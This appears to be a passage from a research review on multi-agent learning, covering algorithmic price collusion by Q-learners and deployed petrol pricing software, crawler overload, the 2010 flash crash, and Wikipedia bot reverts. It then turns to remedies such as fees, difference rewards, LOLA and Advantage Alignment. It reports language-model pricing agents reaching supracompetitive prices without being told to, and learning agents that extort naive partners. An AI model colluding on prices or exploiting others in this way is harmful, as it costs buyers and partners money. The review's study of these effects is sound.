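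Calvano and colleagues let independent Q-learners set prices. Like the pairs that Kimbrough and Lu studied, these agents remembered only the previous round. Each of the two sellers had 15 possible prices, so an agent could face 225 situations. The agents could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. Their random exploration declined over time, and a session ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

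The researchers measured the outcome by profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 percent if they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the setting they examined most closely, average profit gain over 1,000 sessions was 85 percent. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

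To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other agent then cut its price too, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54, and both agents brought their prices back up over the next several rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the agent that made it. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

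Two further tests provided supporting evidence. Agents with no memory cannot punish, and they set prices close to the competitive level. Punishment does not deter agents that give little weight to future profits, and their profit gain fell to 16 percent. The coarse list of prices alone could explain up to 12 percentage points of that gain.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Harrington (2024) identifies a2i Systems as one supplier whose software many German stations adopted.

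No public record lists which stations bought the software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) infers it from how each station's prices behaved. The paper looks for sudden, lasting changes in four markers: how often the station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. It counts a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

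The researchers then had to separate the effect of the software from the reasons for buying it, because a station with an ambitious new manager might install software and also raise its margins for other reasons. They therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision at the brand's headquarters, which might subsidise the software but would know little about any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent on average.

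The effect depended on the local rivals. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives the comparison in its simplest form:

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No significant change |
| 2 | 1 | No change |
| 2 | 2 | About +38% (3.2 cents a litre) |

Stations with no competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software merely predicted demand better. This suggests that the other stations gained because competition weakened. In the version accepted for publication, margins rose by almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted the software.

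The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Assad and her co-authors put the increase for two adopting stations at 28 percent. Between the 2021 draft and the accepted version, the number of markers rose from three to four, the share of stations classified as adopters fell from about 30 to about 20 percent, and the average effect on margins rose from 9 to 15 percent. But in every version, margins rose only where adopters faced competition, and rose most where all the local rivals adopted.

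The inference also holds only if the brand's decision affects margins solely through the software. If a headquarters introduced software and a new pricing strategy at the same time, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the strategy.

Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete, but it has other possible explanations. For example, managers may have taken a year to let the software set prices unsupervised, or the supplier may have improved it. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. The fast response is partly a result of the method, which used response speed as one of the markers of adoption, but the difference between cuts and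 increases is not.

Software can produce this pattern without learning. If a station's software follows a fixed rule of matching every price cut within minutes, its rival gains almost no customers by cutting and has little reason to try. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay on online retail, in which prices rose for all sellers when some adopted faster pricing technology. It also cites Musolff's finding that repricing on Amazon followed patterns consistent with tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues note that by 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices.

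The local rivals may have used the same supplier's program, but the German data do not show whether they did. If they did, the diagnosis would change, because one supplier with access to several competitors' data could coordinate their prices itself. According to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim found that a common pricing algorithm in US rental housing took competitors' profits into account. The 2026 paper matches large batteries in the Australian electricity market to the companies whose software bids for them, and recalculates market results under different bids. It argues that a shared supplier turns common information into correlated behaviour. A program that serves several competitors is closer to a single planner for the sellers than to a group of self-interested learners.

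The German case provides good evidence of harm to drivers. According to the 2021 draft, they paid about 4 cents a litre more where both stations adopted, or 2 euros on a 50-litre tank. The stations probably did well by their own measure, but the database contains prices and not sales, so the researchers could observe margins but not total profits. The claim that the programs learned to keep prices high is still an inference from timing.

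### How long would learning take?

The main objection to applying Calvano and colleagues' simulations to real markets is that their agents learn slowly. At a typical setting, a session took 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if a seller changed its price every five minutes. Costs, customers and competitors would all change in that time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing.

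Calvano and colleagues' agents began to earn more than the competitive profit long before their strategies settled, so buyers could face higher prices while such programs are still learning. Companies could also shorten the learning period in the market by training a program in simulation first.

Training in advance helps less with pricing than with chess, because a seller has to coordinate with a particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The new pairs kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but this still took tens of thousands of rounds at real prices.

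Better algorithms shorten the process further. The agents in Frick's (2026) *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* chose from a continuous range of prices and learned with soft actor-critic, a more efficient method. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at one round every five minutes. In 36 percent of the simulations, the agents also learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

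The choice of algorithm affects the prices that sellers reach as well as how quickly they reach them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a study in which algorithms that learned only from the prices they had actually charged could keep prices near the monopoly level, while algorithms that also estimated what they would have earned at other prices competed. A seller that knows its demand curve could make such estimates, so a realistic pricing program need not learn slowly from its own trials alone.

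### Punishment or habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenge the claim that Calvano and colleagues' agents punish each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. They then froze the agents' policies and tested them further.

When they forced one agent to raise its price, the other cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after a forced price cut. Punishing a rival for raising its price makes little sense if the aim is to keep prices high. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point or cycle from all 225 possible situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance, including a forced cut. Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 92 percent of their sessions and interpreted it as robust cooperation.

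Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the agents with a partner that kept its price high until they undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents had undercut this partner. With partners from other training runs, the agents' average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Finally, they calculated the best plan against each agent's actual partner. A single price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original study, but the best longer plan earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's existing policy. The agents had stopped exploring and never discovered that plan. On this account, prices stay high because neither agent tries anything else, so the outcome is partly a failure to learn.

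Some of the original evidence still stands. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested agents that had memory and gave heavy weight to the future, so their results do not explain why prices fell close to the competitive level when Calvano and colleagues removed either feature. The results also differ on how often the agents reached an equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to the other in the situations that arise. Calvano and colleagues reported this in about half their sessions, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found it in only one pair. They think the earlier calculation considered only a single change of price. Their main experiment also trained the agents for a fixed time. In five pairs trained until they settled, the best plan gained 10.4 percent, so longer training narrowed the gap.

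Other learners may behave differently from simple Q-learners. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes neural-network agents whose high prices did fit a pattern of reward and punishment, and Frick found punishments in some runs. The evidence suggests that several kinds of learner can sustain high prices, but for different reasons.

Buyers pay the same high price whether or not pricing programs sustain it by punishing price cuts, but the difference could affect the legal response. According to *Learning to Charge More*, high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. The US cases have involved agreements between people, including one in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. If a court had to look for a punishment scheme, it would miss high prices that persist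 without one.

### Language models that set prices

The objection about training time largely does not apply to language models, which can adapt by reading past prices and profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who claim to have been the first to test whether language-model agents collude on prices without being instructed to. They found that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that apparently harmless differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices rose.

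In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same model, which may make coordination unusually easy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers sellers that differ in patience and in what they know about rivals' past prices. In its theoretical model, differences in patience undermine collusion.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, whether a seller gains from colluding depends on its discount factor, δ. If both sellers always charge the monopoly price, each expects 33.7/(1 − δ). If one undercuts and the two then compete forever, the one that undercut expects 41.2 + 22.3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is worth more only if δ is at least about 0.4. If one seller has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.3, the patient seller would prefer to collude, but the impatient one would expect 50.8 from undercutting and 48.1 from holding its price.

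The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* use agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and vary which agents can see their competitors' past prices. Real markets are likely to have similar differences in access to price data, along with more than two sellers and several kinds of software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that research on algorithmic collusion has dealt almost entirely with identical algorithms, mostly in pairs. The language-model studies are simulations, so they indicate what these agents could do to prices. The evidence that deployed software has raised prices comes from older kinds of program.

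### Whose results count

Whether high prices count as a social pathology depends on whether system performance includes the buyers. Calvano and colleagues' demand formula can be used to estimate consumer surplus, which is buyers' gain from the market: the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. The table gives totals for 100 potential customers, calculated from the formula and not reported in the study. The middle row uses 1.78, the most common price among pairs that charged the same amount.

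| Price both sellers charge | Sellers' total profit | Consumer surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.78 (learned) | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

If only the sellers count, the learners improved both local and system performance. Competition would then be the pathology, because each price cut helps the seller that makes it but leaves both sellers poorer once the other responds. If the buyers count too, each program's success made the whole system worse. When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.78, the sellers gain 20 units and the buyers lose 27.5. The total falls by 7.5 because some customers who would have bought at the lower price no longer do.

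Adding sellers' profits to buyers' savings is also a choice, because it gives the two equal weight. When petrol costs 4 cents more, most of the extra money moves from drivers to stations, and the total falls only because drivers buy less fuel. An analyst who cares mainly about drivers would count the whole increase as harm, while one who also counts pollution might welcome some of it. Analysts can therefore agree on the prices, profits and policies in a market but disagree about whether the system has failed.

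### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing for data from small code-hosting sites have knocked some of those sites offline. The traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with requests, but the effect was accidental. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were causing dozens of short outages there each week, partly because they requested pages that took a lot of computation to produce.

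The incentives match a tragedy of the commons, because a crawler's operator gets the data while the site and its users bear the burden of serving it. If the site fails, the operators can no longer get its data either.

These reports show that outages happened, but not that learning contributed to them. A crawler can overload a server by following a fixed list of links, and a single badly configured crawler can do this alone, in which case interaction between agents did not cause the outage. The cause is hard to determine from server logs because operators can disguise their crawlers or spread requests over many addresses. If operators raised their request rates because faster crawlers had collected more data, or changed their methods after sites blocked them, the operators were adapting even if their crawlers were not.

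### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced much of the decline to a program that was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

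High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon tried to sell them. As other buyers withdrew, the programs passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading made the market look busy. Because the selling program sold at a rate of 9 percent of trading volume, every extra 10,000 contracts traded allowed it to sell about 900 more. The exchange then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

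Some of this resembles cycling, because each program that tried to reduce its holdings gave others a reason to sell. Unlike drivers who switch roads after a bad trip, the programs did not have to change their rules to produce this pattern. The selling program followed a fixed instruction, and the official account does not require any program to have learned during the crash. Each program may have done what its owner intended, by keeping its holdings small or completing its sales, without earning more as a result.

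The cause is also disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers. In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The records are detailed enough to establish who traded and when, but not how far prices would have fallen without the large sale, the false orders or the high-frequency programs.

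### Wikipedia bots

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that correct links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive work. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined ten years of edits in 13 languages and counted how often bots reverted (undid) one another's changes. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors reverted one another about three times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. The researchers described these exchanges as conflicts between well-intentioned programs.

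A bot also makes far more edits than a person, so the totals alone do not show that bots disagree more often per edit. The larger problem is that not every revert is a conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis, examined what the bots had been doing in each kind of case, and found that the great majority of the supposed conflicts were routine and often cooperative work.

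For example, suppose page A redirects readers to page B, and editors rename B to C. One bot updates A so that it leads directly to C. If the editors later restore the name B, another bot points A back to B. The second edit restores an earlier version of page A, so it counts as a revert, even though both edits were correct when the bots made them.

These bots generally followed rules that their operators had written, and changed only when someone changed the code. Most also performed their tasks well, and the encyclopedia benefited. The edits that looked like years of cycling were largely maintenance, which the researchers discovered only by reading them in context.

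### Evidence that could identify a cause

Researchers could answer some of the open questions about pricing if they had better records. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of the software petrol stations use. Researchers could then use actual adoption dates instead of inferring adoption from price behaviour, and could use suppliers' names to compare rivals that share a program with rivals that do not. If a company introduced its software in randomly chosen towns first, researchers would have even stronger evidence of the software's effect on prices.

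To show that a pricing program learned not to compete, an investigator would need the program itself, preferably in several saved versions. If the version from the first month competed in a simulated market and the version from the twelfth month did not compete in the same market, the program had changed, and the investigator might be able to tell from its update history whether the supplier or the training was responsible. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts and agencies could demand pricing programs and run such tests, which they cannot do with human managers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that an investigator who tested one company's program alone could wrongly clear it, because an agent that keeps prices high with its usual rival may price almost competitively with an unfamiliar one.

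## Remedies that change rewards or learning

When agents cause harm because their rewards don't reflect the harm their choices do to others, a designer can account for it by charging the agents or by rewriting their rewards. The designer can also leave the rewards alone and change how the agents learn, so that they anticipate how others will respond.

### Prices

Jensen and Lesser list pollution taxes, licence fees and auctions of public goods as examples of how people use prices to prevent overuse. Their software example is *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, in which Wellman (1993) coordinated planning programs by treating them as buyers and sellers in an artificial economy.

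In Wellman's system, the designer decides which goods exist and which agents produce or consume them. Each good has its own auction. Agents submit bids stating how much they would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auction sets the price at which supply equals demand. A new price for one good can change how much of another good an agent would buy or sell, so agents keep revising their bids until prices stop changing. Agents don't need to negotiate with one another or know that the others exist.

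Wellman tested the system on a small transport network with two shippers. Each had to move 10 units of cargo and could send any part of it over a shared link. Moving x units over this link costs 2x² + 5x in total. Five units cost 75, or 15 per unit, and six cost 102, or 17 per unit. If the shippers split the total in proportion to their cargo, the sixth unit is charged 17 but adds 27 to the total. The other 10 is an externality that falls on the cargo already on the link. A price of 27 for the sixth unit would include it.

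When the shippers split the cost, each sent 2.86 units over the shared link and transport cost 1,143 in total. Wellman then added a carrier agent for every link, which sold transport at the cost of the last unit carried. His cost formulas imply that each shipper's use of the shared link then fell to 2.14 units. The total cost fell by only 0.6 percent, to 1,136, the lowest possible. The example shows that prices can correct overuse, but not that the correction usually saves much.

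The shippers' own bill rose from 1,143 to 1,514, because the carriers made a profit of 378. Wellman refunded this profit to the shippers in equal shares, which left each slightly better off than before. Without the refund, both would have preferred the overused link.

The result also depends on how Wellman wrote the agents. They all treated prices as given, ignoring their own influence on prices. This is realistic in a market with many small traders, but here a single carrier controlled each link, and a carrier that pursued its own profit could have charged more than the marginal cost. A designer can rule this out only by writing every agent, which is impossible in a market open to other people's agents.

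Prices can also fail to settle. When Wellman let all the agents revise their bids at the same time, they overreacted together and prices swung back and forth. The drivers in Chotibut and colleagues' study kept switching roads in much the same way. Wellman avoided this by having agents bid in random order. The cargo movements then came within 10 percent of the best plan after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1 percent after 72.

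### A fee for the crowded processor

In the processor example, a fee has to deter the eleventh agent from entering but not the tenth. The tenth gets 8 units instead of the 2 it could produce elsewhere, a gain of 6. The eleventh gets 7.1, a gain of 5.1, but its entry reduces the other ten agents' combined total by 9.1 units.

Suppose the operator charges every agent on the processor the same flat fee, in units of work. Any fee between 5.1 and 6 keeps out the eleventh agent but not the tenth. The fee only needs to cancel the newcomer's gain, so it can be less than the full harm of 9.1. The table shows where twenty agents settle under different fees. The totals include the fees because the operator receives them.

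| Fee | Agents on the processor | System total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 14 | 84 |
| 5 | 11 | 96 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 40 |

Setting the fee slightly too high empties the processor and leaves the system worse off than with no fee, while setting it slightly too low does little damage. All twenty agents leave at once because they have the same alternative. If some could do less than 2 units of work outside, they would stay when the fee rose. An operator who does not know how much work the agents can do elsewhere would do better to start with a low fee and raise it while the processor is crowded.

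Whether the fee leaves the agents better off depends on what happens to the money. At a fee of 5.5, ten agents pay 55 units. If the operator keeps it, an agent inside ends up with 2.5 units and an agent outside with 2, both less than the 3 units each gets in the crowded system. If the operator divides the 55 units equally among all twenty agents, those inside have 5.25 and those outside 4.75. Each agent still has the same reason to stay in or out, since an extra entrant would get back only a twentieth of its own fee.

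A fee works on self-interested agents without anyone having to rewrite them or persuade their owners. An ordinary Q-learner would learn to stay out because the fee lowers its reward for entering. But the operator must be able to measure use and turn away agents that do not pay. A processor's owner can usually do both. On the roads in Braess's paradox, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on the shortcut would maintain the planner's best arrangement if someone could collect it from every driver.

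### Difference rewards

A designer who sets the agents' rewards can include the externality without charging anyone. The difference reward does this by comparing the system with and without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

G is system performance. For the eleventh agent, the second term is always 98, because the ten agents inside produce 80 units and the nine others outside produce 18. If the eleventh agent enters, the system produces 96 units and the agent's reward is −2. If it stays out, the system produces 100 units and its reward is +2. The −2 equals the 7.1 units the agent would produce by entering minus the 9.1 units the others would lose, so a difference reward has the same effect as charging each agent for exactly the harm it does to the others.

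The same formula gives the tenth agent 8 for entering and 2 for staying out. Ten agents therefore enter the processor and no more, and the operator does not have to find a fee in the right range.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be had he never been born. They prove that it aligns the agent with the system. The second term does not depend on anything agent i does, so a change in the agent's behaviour raises its reward if and only if it raises G.

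A team reward, which is G itself, has the same property, but changes in other agents' results can hide the effect of an agent's own choice. The difference reward filters out those changes. If another agent does 6 extra units of work on the day the eleventh agent enters, those units appear in both terms and cancel, so the newcomer still receives −2.

The calculation deletes one agent from the record of what all the agents did and works out G again, so it needs no forecast of how the others would have behaved without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer regard this as an important strength. Someone must still know the formula for G, including details such as the 2 units the processor uses on each agent. That is easy in a simulation, but in a fishery or a market the result without one participant can only be estimated.

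Difference rewards also don't coordinate when agents act. If eleven agents are using the processor, each receives −2 and could get +2 by leaving. If all eleven leave at once, the processor is empty and they all have a reason to return. Aligned rewards can therefore still produce cycling unless agents adjust gradually or at different times.

### Routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on simulated computer networks, in which an agent at each router decided where to send its data packets. The baseline was a shortest-path rule, under which each router sent its traffic along the path with the least delay for that traffic, ignoring the delay this caused to others. The rule used exact data on recent loads throughout the network, which no real router has.

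The agents with difference rewards saw only the loads on their outgoing links and learned by a simple method. For each possible decision, an agent looked up the most similar situation in its records and assumed that the reward would be the same. The agents collected their first records while the network still used the shortest-path rule.

The researchers tested four layouts of 5 to 18 routers, each with and without extra links. The table gives the average cost per packet for one version of the Hex network, which has the same layout as the roads in Braess's paradox.

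| Traffic | Shortest path, original network | Shortest path, link added | Difference reward, original network | Difference reward, link added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the new link helped both systems. In heavier traffic, it raised costs under the shortest-path rule, by 21 percent at the highest load, but hardly affected the agents with difference rewards. The paper's tables cover 26 combinations of network, cost formula and traffic. The extra links raised costs in 18 of them under the shortest-path rule, by at most 31 percent, and in 5 under difference rewards, by at most 7 percent.

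These figures are good evidence about the reward but weaker evidence about the learners. In the main experiments, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network made about half of the routing decisions. Wolpert and Tumer introduced this help, which they call steering, to imitate a more sophisticated learner. Without it, the agents did about as well as the shortest-path rule on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network, where more routers had a choice of path. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, their shorter paper from 2000, has the same cost figures for two of the networks but describes the procedure differently, with the agents choosing at random between their preferred path and the one given by the shortest-path rule.

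The experiments do not show that difference rewards work better than a team reward, because they compare the agents only with the shortest-path rule. The agents also used a rough approximation of the difference reward, which removed all traffic going to the same destination from the calculation instead of just one router's traffic. The Hex network has only one destination, so removing that traffic leaves nothing, and the agents' reward there is the same as the team reward.

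### Who would accept a redesigned reward?

A company that owns every router can give all of them difference rewards, and would want to, because delays anywhere in the network hurt it. Separate owners would have reason to refuse. In the processor example, suppose ten of the twenty agents have difference rewards and the other ten pursue their own output. The selfish agents enter and get 8 units each, while the agents with difference rewards see that the processor is full and do 2 units of work outside.

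The system still produces the maximum of 100 units, so the remedy works even if up to ten agents do not adopt it. But the agents that adopt it give up the best places to those that do not, and each owner would do better by switching their agent back to a selfish reward. With fifteen selfish agents, the processor is crowded again and the total falls to 80, even though the remaining five stay away. Reward exchange, which Willis and colleagues tested on apple harvesters, has a similar weakness, because an agent that keeps all its own reward can still collect a share of the others' rewards.

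A fee avoids this problem because it applies to everyone who uses the resource. The choice between charging a fee and changing the agents' rewards depends mainly on what the designer controls. A designer who controls access can charge for it, while one who controls the agents' training can set their rewards without collecting anything.

### Aversion to unequal results

A developer can also make an agent care about how its result compares with the results of others. Hughes and colleagues brought this idea from economics to reinforcement learning in 2018. In its standard form, the agent's reward is

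rᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is what agent i earns, and the sums run over the n − 1 other agents. The weight α reduces the reward when others earn more than agent i, and β reduces it when they earn less. If both are zero, the agent is purely self-interested.

In the four-player public goods game that doubles contributions, each player earns 2 units if everyone contributes. If one player keeps its unit, it earns 2.5 and the others earn 1.5. It is then 1 unit ahead of each of the others, so its adjusted reward is 2.5 − β. When β exceeds one half, this is less than the 2 units it would earn by contributing.

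That makes everyone contributing a Nash equilibrium, but everyone keeping their units remains one too. If nobody else contributes, a lone contributor earns 0.5 units and falls 1 unit behind the rest, so the aversion gives it another reason not to contribute. The weights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so agents that start out selfish may never begin to cooperate. Some learners evidently do reach the better equilibrium, as in the experiments that Hammond and colleagues cite.

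A single selfish player can undo it. Suppose β is 0.6 for three of the players and the fourth always keeps its unit. If the three contribute, each earns 1.5. If one of them stops, it earns 2, the same as the selfish player and 1 more than each of the two remaining contributors. Its adjusted reward is 2 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 1.6, which is more than it got by contributing, even if α is zero. The other two then have the same incentive to stop, and everyone ends up with 1 unit.

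The three averse agents at least stop supporting the selfish one, whereas agents with a team reward might continue. An owner who looks only at raw output would gain half a unit by making its agent selfish, but only until the others stopped contributing. Whether this deters owners depends on how quickly the others respond. The agents also need to know what everyone earns, which competing companies would rarely reveal.

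### Anticipating the other agent's learning

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). The agent's reward stays selfish, but when the agent updates its policy, it takes into account that its partner is about to learn too.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner will take one such step and calculates its own update from the result:

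θ₁ ← θ₁ + η · d/dθ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Here η and α are the two agents' learning rates. The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the first agent treats it. The derivative therefore includes the effect of the first agent's current behaviour on its partner's future behaviour.

Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Agent B cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, and agent A returns a fraction s of B's favours but never cooperates otherwise. A earns (2 − s)q per round and B earns (2s − 1)q. If B cooperates in 10 percent of rounds and A returns half of B's favours, A earns 0.15 per round.

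Returning 60 percent of the favours would cut A's earnings to 0.14, so an ordinary learner in A's position would return fewer. That makes cooperation unprofitable for B, and both agents drift toward defection. A learner that anticipates B's update also accounts for the fact that returning 60 percent makes cooperation profitable for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, B raises its cooperation from 10 to 12 percent, and A then earns 0.168, more than it started with.

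In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. But in the original method, an agent needs its partner's parameters and must assume a particular learning rule to work out the partner's next learning step. A company would be unlikely to share its parameters or learning rule with a competitor.

### Extortion and cooperation

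The illustration also shows how A can take most of the gains. Once B always cooperates, A earns 1.4 units by returning 60 percent of B's favours, and B earns 0.2. If A returned all of them, each would earn 1. A has no selfish reason to do so, since B already gains a little by cooperating and will keep cooperating.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents do learn to extort in this way. They trained learning-aware agents against naive ones, which update their policies as though the environment were fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learning-aware agents pushed the naive ones into unfair cooperation, even when they had started out always defecting.

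When two agents that had learned extortion were trained further against each other, both learned to cooperate, because each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more. But agents trained only with other learning-aware agents did not escape mutual defection. They never saw a partner learn in response to their own behaviour, so they did not learn that a conditional strategy could change what others do. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reached stable cooperation.

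Meulemans and colleagues use this result to explain why LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its actual partner's policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the partner, which may itself be trying to extort, and the agents learn to cooperate. If the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner is too easy to influence, so the agents try to extort each other and earn little. Looking further ahead made the collective result worse, even though each agent was pursuing its own reward more thoroughly.

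The method Meulemans and colleagues developed does not need the partner's parameters or a formula for how the partner learns. Each agent reads a long record of many consecutive games with the same partner, so it can observe how the partner changes between games. The method credits an early action with its effect on rewards in later games, including effects that occur because the partner learned from that action. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current game, and groups that Meulemans and colleagues trained with those methods fell into defection.

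The trained agents also had to infer what kind of partner they faced from the record alone, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context inference. The agents cooperated with one another, but when they faced a naive learner, they cooperated in the early games and exploited it toward the end.

Meulemans and colleagues obtained similar results in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and fired at each other less often than agents trained by the earlier methods did. Naive agents paired with learning-aware ones did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

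Unlike a difference reward, this method would give an owner a selfish reason to use it, because the agent earns more against partners that do not use it. As more owners adopted it, the naive learners on which cooperation depended could eventually disappear, but a developer could keep simulated ones in the training group. The experiments involved two players at a time, so they do not show whether the method would work with the larger number of agents that usually share a fishery or processor.

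### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a much simpler formula. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the agent would normally expect in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

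A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

Here A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the two agents' advantages at time t, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The sum runs over all earlier times k, so it measures how well things have recently gone for the agent.

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 0.5, and the agent's last two advantages were 2 and then 1. Their discounted sum is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. If helping has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner, its adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.45 × 2.52 = 0.63, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the last two advantages had been −2 and −1, the adjusted advantage would be −1.63, and the agent would become less likely to help. The rule produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

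Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment against agents that do not use it. In a negotiation game, two agents divided items that one valued at 5 and the other at 1. Ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything and did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate when ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and were not exploited by an opponent that always bid high.

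They then tried Commons Harvest, the apple game in which Willis and colleagues' groups of five or more agents had stripped the map of apples. Five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two agents that harvested greedily. On a scale where 0 is the reward of a random agent and 1 is that of an agent trained to exploit the others, the five copies averaged 1.63 each. No other method, including PPO with summed rewards, averaged more than 0.94. The five copies kept more apple patches alive for longer.

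This is the strongest result of the group for a shared resource, but the researchers trained ten agents from different random starting points and, following the rules of a contest, reported the best one. The score therefore shows what the method can achieve, not what a designer should expect from a single training run.

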